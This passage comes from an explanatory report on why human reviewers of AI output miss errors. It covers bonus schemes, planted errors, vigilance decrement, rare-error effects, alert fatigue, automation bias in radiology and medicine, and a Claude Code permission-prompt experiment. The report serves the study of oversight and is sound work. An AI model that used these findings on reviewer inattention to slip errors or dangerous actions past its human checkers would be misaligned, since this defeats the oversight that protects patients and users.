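More complex bonus schemes don't solve the problem if they depend only on whether the submitted work is correct. Yin and colleagues prove that the necessary payment grows without limit as p shrinks under any such scheme, including random spot checks, comparisons with colleagues and rewards for overall accuracy. For simple bonuses, it grows at least in proportion to 1/p. For the wider class, their lower bound grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p when workers care only about average pay. Spot checks fail because the AI probably got a randomly chosen reply right, so the reply's accuracy reveals almost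 nothing about whether the nurse checked it.

The proofs assume that workers never have to pay their employer. A fine for each missed error would give the nurse the same incentive as the bonus, and would require no payment for correct replies. But at an error rate of 0.1%, the fine would have to be 5,000 minutes' pay, or about two weeks' wages. Few people would accept a job on those terms, since even a nurse who checked every draft fully would miss one dangerous error in five.

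Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three ways a rational firm might respond. It could limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The article also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. If all five of the clinic's dangerous drafts were among 25 about medicines, the error rate in that group would be 20%, and each three-minute check would save the nurse an average of 14.4 minutes. She could skim the other 75 and spend 225 fewer minutes a day on checks without missing any more errors.

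*Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes the same free-riding in finance. Better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even when the worker has shirked, so the employer has to pay the worker more to make effort worthwhile.

Two experiments support the claim that reviewers make less effort as AI improves. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave a random subset of the recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the better AI performed worse than those with the weaker one. They spent less time on each résumé and followed the recommendations blindly, while recruiters with the weaker AI stayed more alert and improved with practice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in *Designing Human-AI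 Collaboration* that people checking facts online made less effort when the AI's predictions were confident. Estimates of how much money it would take to restore that effort are still mostly theoretical.

### Bonuses that reward the right effort

Money can also make people look careful without making them more accurate. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a person who can accept an AI's answer or work the problem out alone. If the effort costs λ, a correct answer earns γ and a wrong one loses β, the person does better by accepting whenever

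P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − λ ÷ (γ + β).

Suppose the person is right 90% of the time and the AI 85%, and saving the effort is worth a tenth as much to the person as getting a correct answer instead of a wrong one. The threshold for accepting the AI's answer is then 80%, so the person gains by accepting it even though their own answer is more likely to be correct.

To test a remedy, the researchers asked 180 people to identify up to 30 distorted images in five minutes, with an AI's suggestion and confidence level on the screen. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the image independently. The third also earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 6 more if they had chosen to solve the image independently when the AI's confidence was low.

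| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the suggestion without trying to solve the image | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy on all images attempted | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

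Paying for independent work on every image greatly reduced reliance on the AI but slightly reduced accuracy. Participants often chose to solve an image and then submitted the AI's answer. In some cases they had reached the same answer themselves, which happens more often as people solve more images, but several participants said they did it for the money. The targeted bonus improved accuracy by 7.4 percentage points on the images where people had the most to contribute.

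That improvement took time and mental effort. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images gives roughly 16 correct answers per person without a bonus and 15 with the targeted one. The targeted bonus is therefore better only if a wrong answer does more harm than an unfinished one, as it often would in the clinic. But a bonus for opening the patient's record would probably teach the nurse to open and close it without reading it, and a bonus for edits would encourage needless rewrites.

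Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors in a small share of the outputs and pay a bonus for each one the reviewer catches. An inattentive reviewer can't earn this bonus by relying on the AI. The reward for checking then depends on how many errors the employer plants, not on how many the AI makes. If the clinic planted errors in two of every 100 drafts, the bonus for each catch would have to be worth 250 minutes' pay. A nurse who caught 80% of them would earn an average of 400 minutes' pay per 100 drafts for 300 minutes of extra checking. This is expensive, but the cost stays the same however good the AI becomes. The scheme also works only if the nurse can't tell planted errors from real ones, and the clinic must remove any planted errors she misses before they reach a patient.

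### Accountability without time or authority

Employers more often try to raise L by making reviewers responsible for mistakes. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, a theoretical paper by De Chiara, Manna and Singh, finds that holding the operators of an AI system liable for its errors can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. In the inequality, a larger L has little effect if d is close to zero. For example, a receptionist who doesn't know what warfarin does gains little from checking a reply about it, whatever the penalty.

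Reviewers may also skip checks because they lack time. Fully checking 100 drafts and editing 30 of them takes 620 minutes, but an eight-hour shift has only 480. Skimming all 100 and editing 30 takes 320 minutes, which leaves 160, enough to fully check 53 of the drafts. If the clinic holds the nurse responsible for all 100 replies, it is blaming her for not fully checking 47 that she had no time to check.

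Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) warns that users of AI agents risk becoming "liability sponges", a modern form of the double-bind that Woods described. It says that to oversee a system effectively, people must know what it can do, see its actions, control its behaviour and be able to intervene in time. *Check the box!*, a study of AI tools for shortlisting job applicants, found that how intensively people checked affected the quality of their decisions. It concluded that employers need to consider both how the work is organised and how the technology is designed.

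### When skipping is sensible, and when people misjudge

Some checks take more time than they save. Suppose 2% of drafts about opening hours are wrong, and each mistake leads to a ten-minute phone call for the clinic. A check that caught every error would save an average of 0.2 minutes per draft but take three minutes, so the nurse and the clinic should both want her to skim these replies. Skipping the check is sensible when the clinic has measured the error rate for that kind of message, the worst likely result is minor and easy to reverse, and the reviewer can recognise such a message without doing the full check.

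The ibuprofen question does not meet the last of these conditions, because it looks harmless until the nurse opens the medication list. She can also underestimate L in other ways, for example if a bleed happens weeks later and another hospital treats it, so nobody connects it to her reply.

Estimates of p can be even worse when reviewers skim, because they don't count the errors they miss. If five of 100 drafts are dangerous and the nurse's skim catches one, she sees an error rate of 1%, well below the 4.2% at which she would start checking. Even a nurse who checks fully finds only four and may conclude that the effort isn't quite worth it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) summarises a paper by de Véricourt and Gurkan, which shows mathematically that people who supervise machines may never learn whether the machine is better than they are, partly because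 of biased verification.

A run of good results can mislead reviewers as well. If 5% of drafts contain a dangerous error, ten in a row will contain none about 60% of the time. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop they caused.

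People may also look for errors in the wrong places. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) examines the idea that people predict an AI's performance from what humans find easy or hard, although AI can fail at tasks that humans find easy. A nurse who thinks this way might carefully check a long explanation of a rare disease and skim a two-line answer about a painkiller.

In Qi and Wang's model, workers divide limited time between doing each project well and completing more projects. If they judge the AI accurately, a better AI improves their total output. If they overrate it, they cut their effort on each project too much, and over some range a better AI lowers their total output. Workers who underrate the AI still benefit as it improves, but more slowly, because they spend time on checks that add little.

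Qi and Wang find that telling reviewers the true error rate is particularly valuable when they overrate the AI. When reviewers underrate it, the correction can leave the employer worse off. Suppose the clinic's nurse believes that 5% of drafts are dangerous and checks them all, but an audit puts the figure at 3%. By her own calculation, she should now start skimming, even though each check would still save the clinic an average of 36 minutes. The clinic should therefore make the check easier or give her a larger stake in the result before telling her the figure.

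## How long careful checking lasts

A nurse who means to check every draft fully may still be less careful with the ninetieth draft than with the first, or in her fortieth week with the software than in her first week. If so, a detection rate that the clinic measures on one quiet morning will overstate the share of errors she catches during the rest of the year. A common remedy is a break every half hour or so, but that figure comes from research on a very different task.

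### The clock test

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more and more signs of submarines as their watch went on, despite extensive training and an obvious motive to find them. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test Mackworth designed. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step per second, and reported whenever it skipped a step. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or on 1% of its movements.

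According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In many later experiments the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Psychologists call this fall in the detection rate the vigilance decrement.

Mackworth also found ways to reverse the decline. Participants who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered fully. Others had to listen for a phone call while they watched the dial. Waiting for the call worsened their performance overall, but they improved sharply when it came and a voice urged them to try harder.

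These results may not apply to the nurse. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of such experiments and report that by 1971 the psychologist Donald Broadbent had concluded that detection falls when signals are fleeting, but not when they stay in view. A draft reply stays on the screen until the nurse deals with it. She also sees far fewer items. At five minutes per full check, she gets through six drafts in half an hour, while Mackworth's participants watched 1,800 movements in the same time.

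In the 1970s, Raja Parasuraman found that people doing laboratory tasks became worse at telling signals from non-signals mainly when events came quickly and they had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. The nurse also has to compare from memory if the patient's record and the draft are in separate windows, though she works at her own pace.

### A stricter standard of evidence

A falling detection rate doesn't have to mean a loss of sensitivity. People may instead have raised their criterion, the amount of evidence they want before they call something wrong. Signal detection theory measures it as

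c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false rejection rate)],

where a higher c means a stricter standard.

For a nurse with a detection rate of 60% and a false rejection rate of 10%, c is 0.51. Suppose that by mid-afternoon she is more reluctant to interfere and rewrites 5% of the good drafts instead of 10%. If she can tell good drafts from bad as well as before, her detection rate drops from 60% to about 46%, and her c rises to 0.88. Her manager would see fewer needless edits and might think she was improving.

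People become stricter about what they report as time passes, and this shift explains much of the vigilance decrement, the fall in detections over time. Klein and Feltmate quote a 1970s review by John Swets, who found the shift consistently and said it often accounted for the whole fall. Whether people also lose sensitivity is still disputed. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found such losses in a wide variety of tasks, but Thomson and colleagues later argued that many of them are a statistical artefact. When people almost never raise a false alarm, becoming stricter can't reduce false alarms any further. Only the detections fall, and the standard formula then shows a loss of sensitivity that never happened.

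### When errors are rare

People also become stricter about what they report when they rarely find anything. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with artificial baggage images. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose about fourfold, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. This low-prevalence effect doesn't depend on a long session.

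*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rare targets raised the criterion by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, so the true average may be lower. Professionals showed no detectable advantage over novices. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, and the clinic's rate of dangerous drafts, 5%, is at the upper end of that range.

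Becoming stricter is partly sensible. In the simplest version of the theory, a reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes down should call an output wrong when

likelihood ratio > (1 − p) ÷ p × (cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of a miss).

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the output is wrong than if it is correct, and p is the share of outputs that are wrong. If a needless rewrite and a dangerous reply were equally bad, the threshold would be 1 when half the outputs are wrong and 19 when 5% are. But a needless rewrite loses the clinic four minutes and a dangerous reply loses it about 2,000, which lowers the threshold in the 5% case to 0.04. The nurse should therefore act on even a faint suspicion. The danger is that she will adjust only to how rare errors are, because she experiences that every day and seldom sees their consequences.

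Experts in the field show the same pattern. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe tested mammogram readers. The readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common, HealthManagement reports in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Some of that gap may arise because people often read differently when they know they are in a study.

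A particular type of error can also be much rarer than errors overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players search luggage. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of the ultra-rare ones. Five in 100 of the nurse's drafts may be dangerous, but she might see an interaction between ibuprofen and warfarin only a few times a year.

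The effect may be weaker in the clinic than in the laboratory because the nurse isn't told after each check whether it was right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people got this feedback after every trial, probably because they learned from a long run of "correct, nothing there" how rare targets were. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even shifted the other way and widened their idea of what counted as a target. A nurse who did this might start to treat harmless phrasing as an error once the AI stopped making serious ones. In search tasks, though, leaving out feedback has mostly weakened the low-prevalence effect without reversing it.

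People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. In checking text, this may matter more than a strict criterion for calling something an error, because the evidence of an error is often outside the draft.

### Readers who set their own pace

The best evidence from real work contradicts the half-hour rule. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed decisions by 360 specialists who read mammograms from about 1.07 million women in England. The study counted how many cases each specialist had read since their last break of at least 20 minutes.

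| | Start of session | 100th case | 200th case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for further tests | 4.66% | 3.69% | 3.24% |
| Average time per case | 73.7 seconds | 60.6 seconds | 55.1 seconds |

The readers got faster and raised fewer false alarms, while their cancer detection rate didn't change significantly. Most took more than two hours to read 200 cases. The order of the cases doesn't explain the pattern, because in part of the data two readers went through the same batch in opposite directions and the recall rate fell for both.

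"No significant change" does not rule out a small decline. The researchers estimated that every five extra cases multiplied the odds of finding a cancer by 0.998. Over 200 cases, that amounts to a fall of about 8%, with a margin of error from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists reported that detection fell by 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. The English estimate implies a fall of about 4% over the same number of cases, so the two results are similar even though the studies reached different conclusions. Both are consistent with a gradual rise in the criterion that reduces detections only slightly.

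Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that these readers held up better than Mackworth's participants because a mammogram stays in view, readers can take as long as they want, and they care about finding cancer. These reasons could also apply to the nurse. But the mammogram readers examined at least 5,000 women's images a year, and experts can often sense within a fraction of a second that an image contains something abnormal. They could cut their time per case by a quarter and lose little. The nurse can't tell from a fluent draft what is on the patient's medication list, so if she cuts a five-minute check by a quarter, she may skip the step that would reveal the error.

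### Years of clinical alerts

Hospitals and clinics have decades of experience with another stream of mostly unhelpful messages. Prescribing software warns clinicians about drug interactions and allergies, and reminds them about vaccines and tests. Unlike in the nurse's case, the machine is pointing out a possible mistake by the person. But clinicians also have to find the few messages that matter among many that don't, and when they stop responding, it is usually called alert fatigue.

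Ancker and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. In their own study of New York clinics, the typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about 19% of them. The same clinicians received about 1,000 drug alerts a year and accepted fewer than 1% of them.

More than a quarter of these reminders were repeats that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Besides the 30% drop with each extra reminder per visit, acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. By that estimate, a clinician whose reminders were 40% repeats would accept about a third fewer than one whose reminders were 20% repeats.

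The evidence on whether alerts lose their effect over months is mixed. New reminders kept their effect in the New York clinics. But Ancker and colleagues cite a study of alerts asking clinicians to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The difference may be because a reminder about a due vaccine helps the patient in the room, while a recruitment request mainly helps someone else.

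Override rates show how people respond to a stream of alerts, but not how many real dangers they miss, because clinicians are often right to dismiss an alert. There is less evidence on vigilance itself. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a survey of British nurses in which those with more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those with fewer than ten. The nurses judged their own vigilance, and busier wards may both produce more alerts and tire nurses more.

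### Permission prompts

The most direct recent evidence on checking AI comes from programming. Claude Code, a coding assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything harmful.

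Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and the gap between them may not be the steep vigilance decrement it looks like. If testers who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts before the dangerous one appeared, the late group would contain more careless people from the start. An experiment that placed several dangerous commands in each session could separate declining vigilance from this difference between the groups.

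The decline over the session also explains only a small share of the approvals. Even if breaks had kept every tester performing as well as the early group, 179 would have refused the command instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved it.

The testers worked in a prepared environment, not on their own projects, so the loss L that drives a reviewer's choice to check was close to zero. People protecting their own code might well do better. The company also published the results to support a product change that replaced most permission prompts with an automated check, and poor human performance strengthened its argument. But the commands were meant to be obvious and the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made detection easier.

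Anthropic's figures from ordinary use suggest that the kind of question reviewers are asked matters as well as the number. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans, in which Claude sets out what it intends to do before it starts. Most single commands are safe, so a high approval rate is partly justified, and people may reject a plan because they have changed their minds rather than because they found a mistake. Still, users can judge a plan against what they wanted, while a single command often makes sense only to someone who has followed every step before it.

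Many users had also turned off some or all of the permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A log that records only how people answer prompts would miss this decline in checking, because skipped checks produce no prompts.

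### "Brain fry"

Reviewers report strain, but their reports don't measure how many errors they miss. In *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 workers at large US companies for Boston Consulting Group (BCG). They defined brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it. Some described a buzzing feeling, mental fog or headaches.

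Oversight seemed to be part of the problem. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports that workers whose AI tasks needed a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting generated text, put in 14% more mental effort and reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People using up to three AI tools said they had become more productive, but those using four or more reported much lower productivity. According to UNLEASH (2026), workers with brain fry reported 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones than those without it.

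Respondents were surveyed only once, so the results can't show what caused what. Heavy oversight may tire people, but companies may also give the most oversight to staff whose jobs were already demanding. Tired people may remember more of their mistakes, or make more for reasons unrelated to AI. The question named AI as the cause of the fatigue, so respondents had to judge for themselves whether AI was to blame. It also asked whether they had *ever* felt this way, so the 14% could include people who felt it only once. The survey gives employers a reason to ask reviewers how they are coping, but it doesn't establish how many tools or hours make checking unsafe.

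### Tired, bored or used to it

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why careful checking fades. The first is that attention is limited and runs down with use. The second is that the task is too dull to hold people's attention, so their minds wander. The third is that people start out expecting more errors than there are, then adjust as they learn that errors are rare.

If nurses check less carefully because their attention is depleted, rest would restore it. If they are bored, they need a change of task or an interruption. Nurses who have learned that errors are rare may still expect the next draft to be fine, even after a full rest.

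The idea of a limited supply has been popular outside the laboratory as "decision fatigue". *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* lists the best-known evidence. Israeli parole boards granted more requests early in the day and after a meal break, and doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes an analysis of more than 600,000 earnings forecasts, which were less accurate when analysts had issued many that day.

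In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) argue that most of this research is weak. Few researchers had stated their predictions before looking at the data, and almost any change over a day can be interpreted as fatigue afterwards. Patients and prisoners seen late may also differ from those seen early. Critics of the parole study argued that it overstated the effect, and later studies of judges have had mixed results.

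The researchers therefore registered their predictions in advance and tested them on nurses who answer Sweden's national medical advice line. These nurses' work is fairly close to that of the clinic's nurse. The calls are hard and repetitive, and callers reach whichever nurse is free, so nurses can't save the difficult ones for later. The researchers compared nurses near the end of a morning shift with nurses who were taking calls during the same hours but had just begun an afternoon shift, and they compared calls before and after breaks. They predicted that tired nurses would fall back on their own most common rating and play safe by rating more cases as urgent.

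Neither happened. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect. An earlier published study of a similar job, giving advice by telephone, had found that urgency ratings rose with the time or workload since the last break, but this study did not find that effect. It didn't measure whether the ratings were right, and a tired nurse could miss a symptom without changing her overall pattern of ratings. But the results are strong evidence against the simple idea that each decision uses up some of the capacity for the next.

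Mackworth's phone call is also hard to explain by a drained mental supply, since participants improved without resting first. Klein and Feltmate describe a re-analysis of 30 published studies that supports learned expectation. Participants at first overestimated how often signals would appear, then reported fewer as they adjusted. Expectation could also explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly even at the start, if they arrived with a habit of approving prompts. Nobody has tested that, and Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover every case.

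### Breaks, rotation and session limits

Breaks work well in the laboratory. Mackworth's half-hour rest helped, and in an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. The benefit is less clear in real work. When English mammogram readers came back from a break of 20 minutes or more, they recalled more women for further tests but did not find significantly more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend uninterrupted sessions whose length the readers choose themselves. The nurse has other good reasons to take breaks, but her clinic can't count on them to raise her detection rate.

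Some fields already limit how long people check without a break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention rules that call for a break every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage screening. One airport study compared screeners who worked for 20 minutes with others who could choose when to stop, up to 60 minutes. Both groups caught the same share of simulated threats, and those who chose when to stop felt more engaged. Detection fell over time only when the images came quickly.

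Pace therefore matters at least as much as session length. The clinic's nurse already has too little time to check all 100 drafts fully, and taking a break leaves her even less time for each remaining draft.

Rotating reviewers between checking and other work should help if boredom is the cause. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, from experiments on breaks and interruptions, and some current advice conflicts with it. Rogelberg reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who spent eight months studying a technology firm, suggest gathering AI work into one block of the day and pausing before difficult decisions. A clinic could try both arrangements, but it would have to compare the errors nurses catch as well as how they feel.

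Using fewer tools at once is a reasonable precaution, though the BCG survey only weakly supports a limit of three. Laboratory results on monitoring several things at once conflict. In one experiment that the National Academies describe, people watching three displays began to miss more signals almost immediately. In others, people monitored up to 36 sources for hours with little or no decline in detection, but they missed many signals throughout.

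If reviewers have learned to expect no errors, the remedy is to change that expectation. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that improved detection was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people were told whether they were right. It also increased false alarms. A review queue could use planted errors to create similar bursts, although in one simulation of breast screening, inserting test cases did no better than using a second reader.

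Employers can also cut the number of needless checks. Ancker and colleagues suggest cutting repeated alerts for the same patient first. Some mathematical models also cap how many cases each reviewer receives.

The studies of clock hands, luggage, mammograms and permission prompts didn't measure how many AI-written drafts a person can compare with a patient's record, or for how many minutes, before the detection rate falls. A limit such as "no more than 30 minutes" or "no more than 50 drafts" may be sensible, but it is a guess.

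A clinic that wants to work out its own time limit for checking needs a lot of data. If a nurse's detection rate fell from 60% early in her sessions to 45% late in them, the clinic would need about 170 dangerous drafts from each period to distinguish the fall from chance by the usual statistical standards. At five dangerous drafts a day, one nurse would take 68 working days to see all 340, and the clinic would have to find out about every one she missed.

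## Which errors a non-expert can catch

A rested nurse with plenty of time will still miss an error if nothing in front of her reveals it. The same reviewer may catch nearly all errors of one kind and almost none of another, and a single detection rate hides that difference. A clinic should sort errors by what a reviewer needs in order to catch them before it decides who should review its drafts.

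| Error | Example in a draft reply | What reveals it | Who can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | The draft breaks off in mid-sentence | A glance at the screen | Anyone |
| Contradiction inside the text | Two tablets a day in one line, never more than one in another | Reading the whole draft and comparing its parts | Anyone who reads all of it |
| Conflict with a source at hand | The appointment date differs from the one in the record | Opening the source and comparing | Anyone who can find and understand the source |
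| Omission | Advice on a sore knee leaves out when to seek urgent help | Comparing the draft with a checklist or with one's own answer | A lay reviewer with a good checklist, or someone who knows the subject |
| Error that only subject knowledge reveals | The draft blames swollen lips on food, but the patient takes ramipril, which can cause dangerous swelling | Working out the answer independently | Someone who could have written the reply |

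A clinic can make some of the errors in this table easier for non-experts to catch. If its guidance lists medicines that shouldn't be taken together, a receptionist can look up ibuprofen and warfarin and find the conflict. The list won't help with the swollen lips unless it also covers side effects.

Even specialists struggle to catch an AI's omissions, because nothing on the screen prompts them to look. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cases without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers also spent less time looking at cancers the AI missed. The study was small and deliberately included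 many AI errors, but it suggests that reviewers can take a missing warning as reassurance.

A second AI may not catch the omissions that a non-expert misses. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether language models could tell when medical answers left out information critical to patient safety. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.49 and 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read more than 90% of all the answers.

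Even people who know the subject disagree about which answers are wrong. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators at beginner, advanced and expert level checked 70 chatbot answers to questions about medicines for factual errors. Beginners reported errors in 46% of the answers, advanced evaluators in 33% and experts in 56%, and the researchers judged the agreement between them insufficient. A reviewer who reports more errors may be catching more real ones or flagging more statements that are correct, so a clinic can't judge how well its staff review answers by how many errors they report.

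### Feeling vigilant and being vigilant

In their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues compared silent defects with visible failures, which came with a failed test and a comment explaining the problem. In each of two rounds, the agent wrote each participant three short functions: one correct, one with a silent defect and one that failed visibly.

Participants readily identified the visible failures, partly because they could not submit a function until it passed the supplied test. They fixed only 39% of the silent defects.

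Participants could reopen a brief that set out the requirements, but they also had to think of a case in which the program would violate them. One function was supposed to merge overlapping class times, but it also merged classes when one began exactly as another ended. Only one of the 12 participants who got this version fixed it. Another function left people who attended several classes off some of the class lists, and three of 12 participants fixed that. One successful participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the program ignored capitalization, tested it and saw the program fail.

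The nurse faces the same difficulty when she checks a draft against a rule. She can compare an appointment date directly with the record, but she can apply "avoid this drug in kidney disease" only if she realises that she needs the patient's latest kidney results.

Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed an error. They rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) in which they left a silent defect unfixed. Average confidence was 4.08 on the task that one in 12 people got right and 4.50 on the one that nine in 12 got right. A clinic that sends a reply to a second reader only when the first feels unsure would therefore let through most of the errors the first reader misses.

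People's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative, but only for comparing the same person's checking across tasks. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher, out of 5, on the task where they caught it. People who gave themselves higher ratings than others did didn't tend to check more. If a nurse says she checked a reply less carefully than usual, that could be worth acting on, but her manager would learn little from comparing her ratings with another nurse's.

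Observers can also misjudge how carefully someone is checking. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed a silent defect and 43% when they didn't, possibly because they were reading and thinking. Software that treats an idle keyboard as inattention could therefore mistake careful checking for a lapse. Eye movements and heart and breathing measurements did not reliably separate good checks from poor ones, but time on the task did. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairs, so five more minutes might not have helped people find the defects they missed.

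Participants saw their results after the first round, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised more of the defects and seemed to choose better what to check. Their confidence barely changed. Because everybody got the feedback, practice may explain some of the improvement.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after a correct task in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the drop needs to be tested in a larger study.

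### Specialists given wrong advice

Subject knowledge gives only partial protection against wrong advice. In the mammogram experiment mentioned earlier, radiologists rated images on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and 12 of the 40 suggestions they received were wrong. On those 12, moderately experienced radiologists did little better than inexperienced ones (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023).

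| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow the AI when it rated an image as more suspicious than it was. No patient depended on the ratings, and *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the share of wrong suggestions was far higher than in systems hospitals use. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have got wrong without the AI.

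That baseline can be high. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The AI suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it still gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time, presumably because the same symptoms misled them. The 17-percentage-point difference is a better estimate of overreliance than the 55.8%, though it could be due to chance. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the system.

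*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, gives firmer evidence that wrong advice does harm. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

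Doctors whose ChatGPT recommendations contained planted errors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment, than doctors whose recommendations had none. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered reasoning scores on the altered cases by about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

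Doctors may also sense that an answer is poor without finding a better one. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians tended to rate biased AI answers neutral or negative. Their own diagnoses still often stayed the same or got worse after they saw these answers, and reading the model's reasoning didn't help.

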